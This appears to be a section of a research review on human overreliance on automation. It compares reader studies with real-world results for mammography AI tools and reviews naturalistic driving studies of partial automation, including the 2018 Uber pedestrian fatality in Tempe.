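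Automatic records can cover many more cases than an observer can, but they are easy to misread. Suppose an AI and a radiologist each flag 5% of mammograms, independently and at random. They will agree on 90.5% of women, almost always because both called the mammogram normal. A high rate of agreement in routine screening is therefore not by itself evidence of reliance. As with the hotel reviews, researchers also need to know what the radiologist thought before seeing the AI's answer.

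The breast radiologists in this hospital behaved very differently from those in the reader studies, who often gave up a right answer for a wrong one. This may be partly because the hospital's radiologists committed to a reading before they saw the AI's marks. They had also had years to tire of its false alarms, while participants in the aneurysm and mammography experiments had just seen a short run of correct results. The hospital's tools date from 2019 or earlier, and radiologists would presumably pay more attention to an AI that raised fewer false alarms. But a reader study that begins by building trust can't show what happens in a department that has lost it. Radiologists there are more likely to ignore good advice than to be misled by bad advice.

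## Mammography aids: from reader studies to screening programmes

That hospital's breast department used a single AI tool, and its radiologists may not be typical. Breast screening allows a much broader comparison because researchers have studied two generations of software, both in reader studies and on hundreds of thousands of women. The older software, computer-aided detection (CAD), performed worse in practice than early tests suggested. Newer AI has badly misled radiologists in some reader studies, yet screening programmes that use it have found more cancers. Reader studies have therefore both overestimated and underestimated the software's overall benefit. They have been more accurate about the narrower question of what radiologists do when the software fails to mark a cancer.

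### How CAD marks entered a reading

CAD software marks spots on a mammogram that might be cancer. Radiologists are meant to read the images unaided first, then look at the marks and decide whether any deserve attention. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes one such product, R2 ImageChecker. It marked around 90% of cancers in an earlier evaluation, but it also put an average of about two marks on each case. If five in 1,000 women have cancer, that is more than 400 marks for every cancer marked.

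American radiologists adopted CAD quickly after Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, began to pay more for readings with it in 2002. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that regulators approved CAD in 1998, but that by 2001 radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. By 2008, they used it for 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms.

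Much of the early support for CAD came from tests of the software alone. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers ran it on selected mammograms and counted the cancers it marked. Such a test can't show what a radiologist would do with the marks.

Tests with radiologists also found benefits. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without CAD. The cases included 31 cancers that the original screening hadn't caught. Radiologists recognized these cancers in 42.1% of readings with CAD and 32.2% without it. But they also recalled more of the women without cancer (23.9% with CAD and 16.9% without). If both changes carried over to a group of 1,000 women, five of whom had cancer, radiologists would find an average of about 0.5 more cancers and recall about 70 more women without cancer.

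*Screening mammograms* (2006) reports a more realistic study of 21,349 mammograms from routine screening. Radiologists recorded a verdict before seeing CAD's marks and another afterwards. They found 105 cancers unaided and eight more with the marks, an increase of 7.6%. This design counts every cancer that a mark adds, but it can't show whether radiologists search less thoroughly the first time because they expect help. It also leaves out cancers that both the radiologist and CAD missed.

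### When CAD left a cancer unmarked

Alberdi and colleagues started from a British trial in which 50 film readers judged 180 cases with and without CAD. On average, CAD made no significant difference to their accuracy. But it had missed too few of the trial's cancers to show how readers respond to its failures, so the researchers assembled a new set of 60 cases. Thirty had cancer, and CAD had missed 20 of these, leaving nine unmarked and marking only the wrong places in the other 11.

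Twenty of the trial's readers judged the new set with CAD. They did so badly that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge it without CAD, to see whether the cases were too hard. The table shows how often each group made the right decision.

| Cases | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
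| 9 cancers, unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy women, falsely marked | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy women, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

The best-known figures are those for unmarked cancers, 21% with CAD and 46% without, which Bernstein and colleagues cite as a precedent for their own X-ray experiment. The missing marks may have made readers less likely to recall women with cancer. But the table shows that readers with CAD also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. With CAD, the odds of a right decision were about half as high for correctly marked cancers, which could easily be chance, and about a third as high for unmarked ones, which could not. However, the researchers hadn't assigned readers to the groups at random, and 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it.

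Some of the cancers were also probably invisible on the mammograms. Six experienced readers looked at them again, knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers used their answers to set aside six cancers, including four of the nine that CAD had not marked. On the remaining five unmarked cancers, readers were right 33% of the time with CAD and 54% without it. The gap is still large, but it is based on five women's mammograms.

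Stephen Taplin and colleagues ran a stronger test, described in Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*. The same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD, six months apart. When CAD hadn't marked a visible cancer that doctors diagnosed within a year, the radiologists identified it 30.1% of the time with CAD and 37.4% of the time without it. When CAD had marked the cancer, they identified it about 83% of the time either way. A missing mark did much less harm than in the British experiment, but the effect was in the same direction. *The message matters* reviews later laboratory work, which also found that people miss more cancers when CAD fails to highlight them than when they have no CAD.

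Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may stop searching too early when they see no marks, or they may notice something ambiguous and decide it is harmless because CAD hasn't marked it. The second would mean using CAD to judge whether spots are suspicious, although its makers designed it only to point them out. This can still make sense. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, 64% of cases carried at least one mark. When false marks are so common, a mammogram without any can be more informative than one with a mark or two.

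### What happened in American practice

Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 American mammography facilities that pooled their records began to use CAD. The records covered 429,345 mammograms, including 31,186 from the seven facilities after they adopted it. At those facilities, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women had cancer in the period with CAD, so the rise could be due to chance. Radiologists detected 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before CAD and 4.20 afterwards.

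Lehman and colleagues later studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women. The 271 radiologists who read them between 2003 and 2009 used CAD for about four in five of the mammograms.

| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Women recalled | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Cancers missed and diagnosed within a year, per 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

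None of these differences was significant. Radiologists with CAD did detect more ductal carcinoma in situ (1.2 cases per 1,000, compared with 0.9), a very early form of breast cancer that may never become dangerous, but they didn't detect more invasive cancers.

The extra recalls at the seven early facilities did not appear in the larger study. Radiologists may have learned to dismiss false marks, as the breast radiologists observed by Lebovitz and colleagues did with their tool. But learning is only one possible explanation, because Lehman and colleagues' results did not change when they left out each radiologist's first year with CAD, and digital images had replaced film in the meantime.

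The most worrying result is that 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without had a sensitivity of 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution, because this was a subgroup analysis and radiologists may have used CAD for harder cases. The comparison also doesn't separate cancers that CAD marked from those it didn't, so it can't show that missing marks caused the difference.

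The reader study by Taplin and colleagues nevertheless predicts practice fairly well. If CAD marks 76% of cancers, as it did in the 2006 study of routine screening, a gain of 0.4 percentage points on those cancers and a loss of 7.3 points on the others would lower overall sensitivity by about 1.4 points. Lehman and colleagues found a difference of two points in practice. The match is rough, and both differences are small enough to be due to chance, but neither study suggests a benefit.

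Reader studies therefore did not generally oversell CAD. The British trial with 50 readers also found no average benefit. The misleading evidence came mostly from tests of the software alone and from studies that counted added cancers but gave too little weight to false alarms. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer they found.

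### Sorting, second reading and late warnings

Newer AI systems can estimate how likely a woman is to have cancer, as well as mark spots. Screening programmes use these estimates in different ways. How the AI could mislead a radiologist depends on what the radiologist sees and when.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI sorted mammograms by risk and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The same paper describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. Even if no radiologist had flagged a case, a high enough AI score sent it to a consensus conference, where radiologists discuss whether to recall the woman.

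The German PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), used AI at two points. The AI tagged the least suspicious mammograms "normal" before anyone read them. For the most suspicious ones, it showed a "safety net" alert only if a radiologist had already called the mammogram unsuspicious.

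| Use of AI | What radiologists see | How a cancer the AI missed could slip through |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | Marks, after a first look | An unmarked area seems safe |
| MASAI | AI support during the reading | A low risk score removes the second reader and may reassure the other |
| PRAIM | A "normal" tag before the reading, or an alert after it | The tag encourages a quick reading |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Nothing until the consensus conference | The AI can't influence the first readings |

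A trial like ScreenTrustCAD can show that AI finds extra cancers, but almost nothing about whether radiologists rely on it too much while reading mammograms. The same is true of *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, in which Google's AI ran in the background at 12 British sites without affecting anyone's care. That study does show that a test on old images can mislead even about how the software itself will perform. Once the AI received live cases, the researchers had to adjust its threshold because the new data differed from the old.

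### More cancers found in Sweden

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, MASAI was the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results by early 2026.

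According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which Sánchez describes, found a smaller difference in detection (6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it) that was just short of statistical significance.

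The number of cancers detected doesn't show how many radiologists missed, so Gommers and colleagues also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. The researchers said the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

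Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that radiologists missed fewer cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers and interval cancers combined. If AI had raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and left interval cancers at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen from 74% to 78%. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm.

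These totals measure the combined performance of radiologists and AI. Suppose the AI's marks helped radiologists find 15 extra cancers, while its low scores led them to overlook five others. The trial would record a gain of ten, and the total wouldn't reveal the overreliance. MASAI is good evidence that any such losses were smaller than the gains, but it doesn't show whether radiologists resisted the AI's mistakes.

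Some of the reliance on AI in MASAI was also outside the radiologists' control. When the AI gave a woman a low score, the programme's rules removed the second reader, however sceptical the remaining radiologist was of the AI. Experiments on whether individuals accept advice don't measure this kind of reliance.

### What German radiologists did with the AI's answers

PRAIM comes closer to measuring reliance, because Eisemann and colleagues recorded how radiologists responded to the AI. The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and the AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. They recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group (37.4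 per 1,000, compared with 38.3), although that difference could be due to chance.

The study wasn't randomized. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it mainly for mammograms tagged "normal", then switched to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this and got similar results from several other methods, but such adjustments are less reliable than random assignment.

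The late alerts resemble laboratory judge-advisor designs, since radiologists gave their own verdict before they saw the AI's. They saw alerts for 2,233 women whose mammograms they had just called unsuspicious, and they accepted 1,077 (48%) and rejected 1,156 (52%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

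These counts give rough estimates of the two reliance ratios. In 2,029 cases the alert didn't lead to a cancer diagnosis. If none of these women had cancer, radiologists kept their right answer in 1,156 cases, an RSR of 57%. This is lower than the 72% in the hotel-review experiment, but accepting an alert only meant asking colleagues to take another look. The consensus conference then dismissed most of the false alarms that individual radiologists had accepted, and recalled 337 women without cancer because of an alert, or 17% of the 2,029.

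RAIR depends on how many of the rejected alerts pointed to a real cancer, which wasn't yet known. If 1% did, RAIR would be about 95%. If 5% did, it would be about 78%. Eisemann and colleagues planned to investigate the rejected alerts after two to three years of follow-up.

Overreliance on a wrong "normal" tag is harder to detect. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged "normal", 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds on those with an alert. The tag may have made them hurry, but tagged mammograms were also presumably easier to read. The researchers couldn't measure reading times in the control group, so they can't separate the two effects.

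The cancers that radiologists found despite a "normal" tag are more revealing. The AI also classified the control group's mammograms, but the radiologists who reported on them used software that didn't display the result. We calculated the rates below from the study's counts.

| Mammograms the AI classified as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of women | 154,891 | 107,164 |
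| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 women | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists in the AI group found these cancers about 45% less often. We would expect this if the tag made them less likely to notice or pursue a cancer. In the British reader study by Taib and colleagues, sensitivity for cancers that the AI had missed fell by about the same proportion.

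The similarity is probably partly luck. With only 45 cancers, the 95% interval for the German figure runs from almost no reduction to about 70%. The groups also weren't assigned at random. Some radiologists in the control group had seen the tag in their worklist before switching software. Others may have switched because they had noticed something suspicious, which would have moved cancers from the AI group to the control group. But if many had done so, we would expect the AI group to have sent fewer tagged women to consensus conferences, and it didn't.

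Even if the tag caused the whole difference, the losses would have been much smaller than the gains. At the control group's rate, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers among the tagged women in the AI group rather than 20, a loss of about 16 compared with 204 diagnoses after alerts. Radiologists can be quite prone to an error without doing much harm if the AI seldom creates the opportunity for it.

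### Better software, similar stakes

Comparing the two generations of software can't isolate the effect of stakes, because the software improved so much. With CAD, radiologists faced at least 2,000 false marks for each extra cancer detected, even on the most optimistic assumptions. In PRAIM, they saw about ten false alerts for each cancer diagnosed after an alert. About one alert in 11 was therefore right, which gave radiologists far more reason to examine each one. Radiologists also used the software differently, and the images and screening programmes had changed.

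The objection is correct, but it matters less for the question of what carries over from the laboratory. A missed cancer was about as serious in 2005 as in 2022, so stakes can't explain why newer AI helped and CAD didn't. The relevant comparison is between tests and practice with software of the same generation. Some of the CAD evidence even comes from the same product, R2 ImageChecker, which both the British readers and the seven American facilities used.

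Comparing laboratory studies with practice doesn't isolate the effect of stakes either. Radiologists in practice have real patients, but they also see far fewer cancers, work under time pressure and know the software better. The comparison can still show whether a laboratory finding also appears in practice despite all these differences. Misses after a missing mark or a false "normal" apparently do, although the evidence from practice is indirect for CAD and statistically weak for PRAIM. We therefore think it would be unwise to assume that concern for real patients protects radiologists from false reassurance.

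Net benefit, by contrast, depends on how often the software is right, how often it raises false alarms and what happens after a radiologist responds. In Kunar's laboratory work, volunteers missed fewer cancers overall, without raising more false alarms, when they searched alone before seeing CAD's marks. PRAIM's alerts followed the same order and seem to have worked well. Radiologists using CAD in American practice were also meant to look at the images first, but that order couldn't compensate for thousands of false marks, and CAD wasn't useful.

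PRAIM's radiologists were still getting used to the AI and, Eisemann and colleagues warn, might behave differently with experience. In the control group, radiologists found only one cancer for about every 4,300 mammograms that the AI had classified as normal. A radiologist who reads thousands of mammograms tagged as normal without finding a cancer may search the next one less carefully, however much they care about the patient.

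## Months of use: partial driving automation on public roads

Drivers who supervise partial automation also make many trips in which nothing goes wrong. An hour-long experiment can measure how people respond to a failure while the system is new to them, but not how they would respond after months of such trips.

Researchers therefore also run naturalistic driving studies, in which cameras and sensors record people during their normal driving, where the danger is real. Several have found that people pay less attention to driving when the automation is on, and in some cases their attention fell further within weeks. It is much less clear how often this stops drivers from catching the automation's mistakes.

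### Why attention might fade

One possible reason is that drivers learn to trust the system. A driver who glances at a phone for two seconds and finds the car still in its lane may look for three seconds next time, since so few lapses end in a crash. This trust should build from one trip to the next.

Sustained monitoring is also hard for people who are trying their best. Scientific American describes a 1948 experiment in which the psychologist Mackworth had British radar operators watch a rigged clock for two hours and look for errors in its sweep. Their accuracy fell sharply after half an hour, and in later versions of the test, accuracy fell similarly after 15 minutes. Undark's *The Real Flaw in Tesla's Autopilot* recounts a flight simulation in which people were more likely to catch an automation failure in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. Psychologists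 call this decline the vigilance decrement. It should grow during a long drive and ease after a rest, even in a driver who doesn't trust the car.

Drivers can also adapt to attention reminders. Most cars with partial automation check whether the driver is holding the wheel or looking ahead, and warn them if not. A driver who learns how long the car waits before warning them can use that time for something else.

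An hour is long enough to observe some of the vigilance decrement, but trust and adaptation can take weeks to develop.

### A month with a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit research organization, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have studied volunteers who each borrowed a car for four weeks. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports on ten people who drove a Volvo S90, whose Pilot Assist system steers within the lane and keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they handled a phone or the car's electronics, or took both hands off the wheel.

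IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that after a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. With adaptive cruise control alone, which manages speed but doesn't steer, they were no more disengaged than when driving manually. These results replaced earlier ones after the researchers found errors in how they had coded the video.

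In a follow-up, *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data from these ten drivers (group A) together with data from 19 others (groups B and C). They broadened their measure of distraction to include eating, grooming and handling objects. The table shows the share of time drivers were distracted on motorways and similar roads. The hours are those with usable video.

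| Group and weeks | Hours with Pilot Assist | Distracted when driving manually | Distracted with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 12.1% | 5.7% |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 2.4 | 12.8% | 7.4% |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 0.6 | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 18.0 | 15.2% | 31.8% |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 7.9 | 18.7% | 33.7% |

In the first two weeks, Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but in the last two they were more distracted with it. They seem to have watched the system carefully at first and then relaxed. Group C was distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist from the start, roughly twice as much as when driving manually.

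The increases in groups A and B are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers in group A provided a total of one hour of usable Pilot Assist driving. They had both hands off the wheel for less than four minutes of it (6.2%, up from 0.5%). In group B, almost all the distraction in weeks 3–4 was eating, grooming and similar activities, which totaled about nine minutes. One driver who regularly ate in the car could account for much of that. The estimated increase in the odds of distraction was about threefold in group A and fourfold in group B, but the 95% intervals are wide, from no increase to elevenfold in group A and from 1.2-fold to 16-fold in group B.

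Some of the change may also reflect who was still using the system. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some drivers tried Pilot Assist cautiously and then gave it up. If so, the later hours came mostly from people who were comfortable with it, and the average would have risen even if no individual driver had changed.

Group C provided far more data, and its drivers' early distraction doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that trust is learned. They averaged two hours with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, compared with 10 to 14 minutes in the other groups. If trust depends on hours of use rather than days since the first drive, these drivers could have gone through their careful phase within the first few days.

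But the groups also differed in other ways. Volvo had updated the software twice by the time group C took part. The researchers had stressed the system's limits when they trained groups A and B, but its benefits when they trained group C. They had also changed the amount of motorway driving they required of recruits. In every group, drivers decided when to switch on Pilot Assist. Someone may turn it on because they want to eat or use a phone, in which case the automation would be partly a response to the distraction rather than its cause.

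### Learning the timing of Tesla's reminders

In *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot system checked for small turning movements of the wheel as a sign that the driver was holding it. If it sensed none, it displayed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver still didn't respond, it began to beep, usually within about 15 seconds. Finally it slowed the car, sounded a continuous tone and turned off its steering for the rest of the trip, which the researchers call a lockout.

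The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. The first two columns of figures in the table are rates per 1,000 miles with Autopilot, and the last is a count.

| Week | Reminders that ended at the first stage | Reminders that escalated | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

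By week 4, drivers triggered first-stage reminders 26% more often than in week 1, but escalated reminders 64% less often. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time they spent looking away from the road rose by nine percentage points, and the share with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 points. They took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how the reminders worked and found "windows of opportunity" for other activities.

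The drivers' habits probably changed more than the increase in reminders suggests. A hand resting still on the wheel could also trigger a reminder, and in week 1 drivers had at least one hand on the wheel when 80% of the reminders began. By week 4 this had fallen to 43%. Multiplying the remaining shares (20% and 57%) by the reminder rates suggests that reminders to drivers with no hands on the wheel rose from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles.

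The evidence about lockouts is weaker. One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the decline mostly shows one person learning to avoid them. Mueller and colleagues also write that drivers learned to respond faster, but in both the first and last weeks, drivers with their hands off the wheel took 2.8 seconds to put one back.

A driver who keeps ignoring the reminders loses Autopilot for the rest of the trip within about half a minute. Drivers got better at avoiding this small, predictable penalty while apparently becoming more relaxed about the risk of a crash, which is improbable but can be deadly. The study can't establish that the reminders caused either change, since nobody drove without them. It also covers only the ten seconds before and after each reminder, so it doesn't show how much drivers looked away over a whole trip.

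### Where drivers looked

Where drivers look is a more direct measure of attention than where their hands are. Morando, Gershon and colleagues analysed 290 non-emergency switches from Autopilot to manual control in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021). Drivers' glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on than after the switch. Before the switch, drivers mostly looked away at things unrelated to driving, down or at the centre of the dashboard, and 22% of those glances lasted more than two seconds. They didn't make up for this by looking at the road for longer in between.

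This design compares each driver with themselves over a short time, so differences between careful and careless drivers can't explain the result. But drivers chose when to take over, and many may have done so because the road ahead needed more attention, for example near an exit. Those drivers would have looked at the road more even if Autopilot had never distracted them.

The same team's *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021) avoids part of this problem by also examining the moments when drivers switched Autopilot on. The 16 Tesla owners it covers immediately looked down more and drove hands-free more. The vigilance decrement can't explain a change that fast, because it takes a quarter of an hour or more to appear in the clock test. The owners seem to have looked away because they expected Autopilot to cope, though tiredness could have made them look away even more later in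 a trip.

Some drivers describe this expectation openly. Nordhoff and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, interviewed Tesla users, one of whom said, "I have gone 44 miles without looking up on Autopilot." Another was comfortable looking away for 15 to 20 seconds to answer an email on a familiar road. That driver had also read the *Wall Street Journal* on a phone while driving an ordinary Honda, so automation doesn't explain all of the driver's inattention.

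### Vigilance as a timely response

An earlier MIT study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman and colleagues, 2019), seems to contradict all this. It examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations" among them. Several people watched each situation, and they agreed that the driver had responded in time in every case. According to Rei's summary on Slashdot, *MIT Study*, drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of the situations and responded quickly in another 4.5%, with the rest classed as "other".

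The studies' findings are easier to reconcile once their definitions are clear. Reagan's team recorded what drivers did with their hands, and Morando's measured where they looked. Fridman and colleagues studied "functional vigilance", which they defined, as quoted in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users*, by a driver's ability to detect critical signals and choose when to drive manually. A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds at a time can count as distracted and still notice nearly every hazard soon enough.

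Looking away becomes overreliance only when the car makes a mistake and the driver lets it continue. The study by Fridman and colleagues therefore came closer to measuring overreliance than the other field studies did, and it found none.

But their method would have missed much of it. They looked for tricky situations around disengagements, so they mainly examined cases in which the driver had already intervened. For example, if Autopilot drifts toward the next lane while the driver is reading and then corrects itself, the driver has over-relied on it, but there is no disengagement to examine. The researchers would probably have noticed an error that the driver missed if it had caused a crash, but the data contained no crashes.

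Finding no late responses in 8,729 tricky situations doesn't rule out rare failures. If the true rate of late responses were one in 2,900, a sample of that size would still contain none about 5% of the time. The drivers in the study covered roughly 112,500 miles with Autopilot, or about 13 miles per tricky situation, so a rate of one in 2,900 would mean one late response about every 37,500 miles. Someone who drove 10,000 miles a year with Autopilot would respond too late about once every four years. Across millions of cars, this would be a serious problem.

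The participants may also have been unusually careful. An openly critical article in The Drive points out that the researchers recruited owners partly through Tesla forums, whose members might want Autopilot to look safe. It adds that people who borrowed MIT's cars had to pass a driving-record check and received more training than most buyers do. All of the participants knew about the cameras, although one who commented on Rei's summary claimed to have ignored them about 99% of the time.

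Fridman and colleagues suggest that drivers stayed alert because they had learned Autopilot's limits and met tricky situations often enough not to trust it too much. If so, the result depends on the system being fairly poor, and drivers could become less vigilant as it improves. Most of the miles in the study were driven with older versions of the software. The finding is therefore weak evidence about how drivers behave with a system that needs their help once in several thousand miles.

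### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Crash investigations show what happens when the driver doesn't respond in time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) documented one such crash in unusual detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

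Uber was developing a system to handle all the driving on mapped routes, unlike the partial automation that carmakers sell. It paid an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and intervene in an emergency. Her task was much like that of someone supervising Autopilot, but the system depended on her even more, because Uber's software switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever it was driving and wouldn't brake hard itself if a collision had become unavoidable.

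| Seconds before impact | Automation | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off braking | Looks up |
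| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because of the operator's steering | Starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. An attentive driver would have had a clear view of her for the full 5.6 seconds. The NTSB concluded that such a driver would probably have had time to avoid her or at least reduce the force of the impact. In a reconstruction under the same lighting, a police officer driving slowly toward the site saw a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet away, though the driver knew where to look.

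The operator looked toward the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. According to phone records, her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Her longest glance of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds, enough time for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. It came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap.

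Learned trust in the automation is a plausible explanation for her inattention, although we can't tell from the records what she was thinking. She had completed the route 73 times with the automation driving, or about 800 miles if each run covered the full 11.2-mile loop, and Uber's test fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency". The strain of monitoring alone doesn't seem to explain it, because the show began streaming at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue.

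Even with this habit, the operator would have noticed most hazards that were visible for five or six seconds, because most of her glances were much shorter. A driver like her could therefore pass every test in Fridman's study and still eventually be involved in a fatal crash. The crash required both a five-second glance at the wrong moment and a software error.

The stakes were high in nearly every sense. A pedestrian's life depended on the operator, watching the road was her job, Arizona law forbade drivers to watch a screen, and a camera was filming her. But Uber rarely reviewed the recordings. It had never reprimanded her, and it had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. It had also stopped putting a second employee in each test car. So she was formally accountable, but unless she crashed, probably no one would notice that she wasn't watching the road.

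### From crash files to rates

Fatal crashes have also involved systems that carmakers sell to the public, including Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise (Suryana, Nordhoff and Calvert, 2025). The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, after Tesla had recalled cars for a software update, and immediately opened another to find out whether the recall had worked. In August 2025, a federal jury in Florida held the driver mostly responsible and Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The driver had Autopilot on and was reaching for a dropped phone.

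In the IIHS article from 2020, Reagan said that investigators had identified driver disengagement as a major factor in every fatal crash with partial automation that the institute knew of. This could be true even if the automation left nearly all drivers attentive, because investigators never see the errors that drivers correct before a crash. Suppose that automation makes 1,000 dangerous errors, that drivers are watching the road during 950 of them and correct them all, and that 20 of the other 50 end in a crash. Every crash would then involve an inattentive driver, even though drivers had corrected 95% of the errors.

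Crashes per mile would be more informative, but often nobody outside the company knows how many miles drivers covered with the automation on. Even when the mileage is known, comparisons with ordinary driving can mislead. Drivers use these systems mostly on motorways, which have the lowest rate of fatal crashes of any type of road. If crashes are three times as common per mile on other roads, a system that works only on motorways will appear three times as safe as manual driving elsewhere, even if it has no effect on safety. The owners of expensive new cars may also differ from other drivers in age, income and caution, and they choose when to use the automation.

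Reagan and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that nobody yet knows whether partial automation makes driving safer or more dangerous overall. An inattentive driver may well be safer in a car that keeps itself in its lane than in one that doesn't. The system can therefore make lapses of attention more frequent but less harmful, and the field studies measured only the lapses.

### How far danger protects drivers

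Deadly stakes did not prevent overreliance. The Tempe crash alone shows that a trained supervisor can let automation continue when it is wrong, even with a life at risk. The field studies show that looking away or taking both hands off the wheel isn't limited to the few drivers who end up in crash reports, although some drivers do it far more than others.

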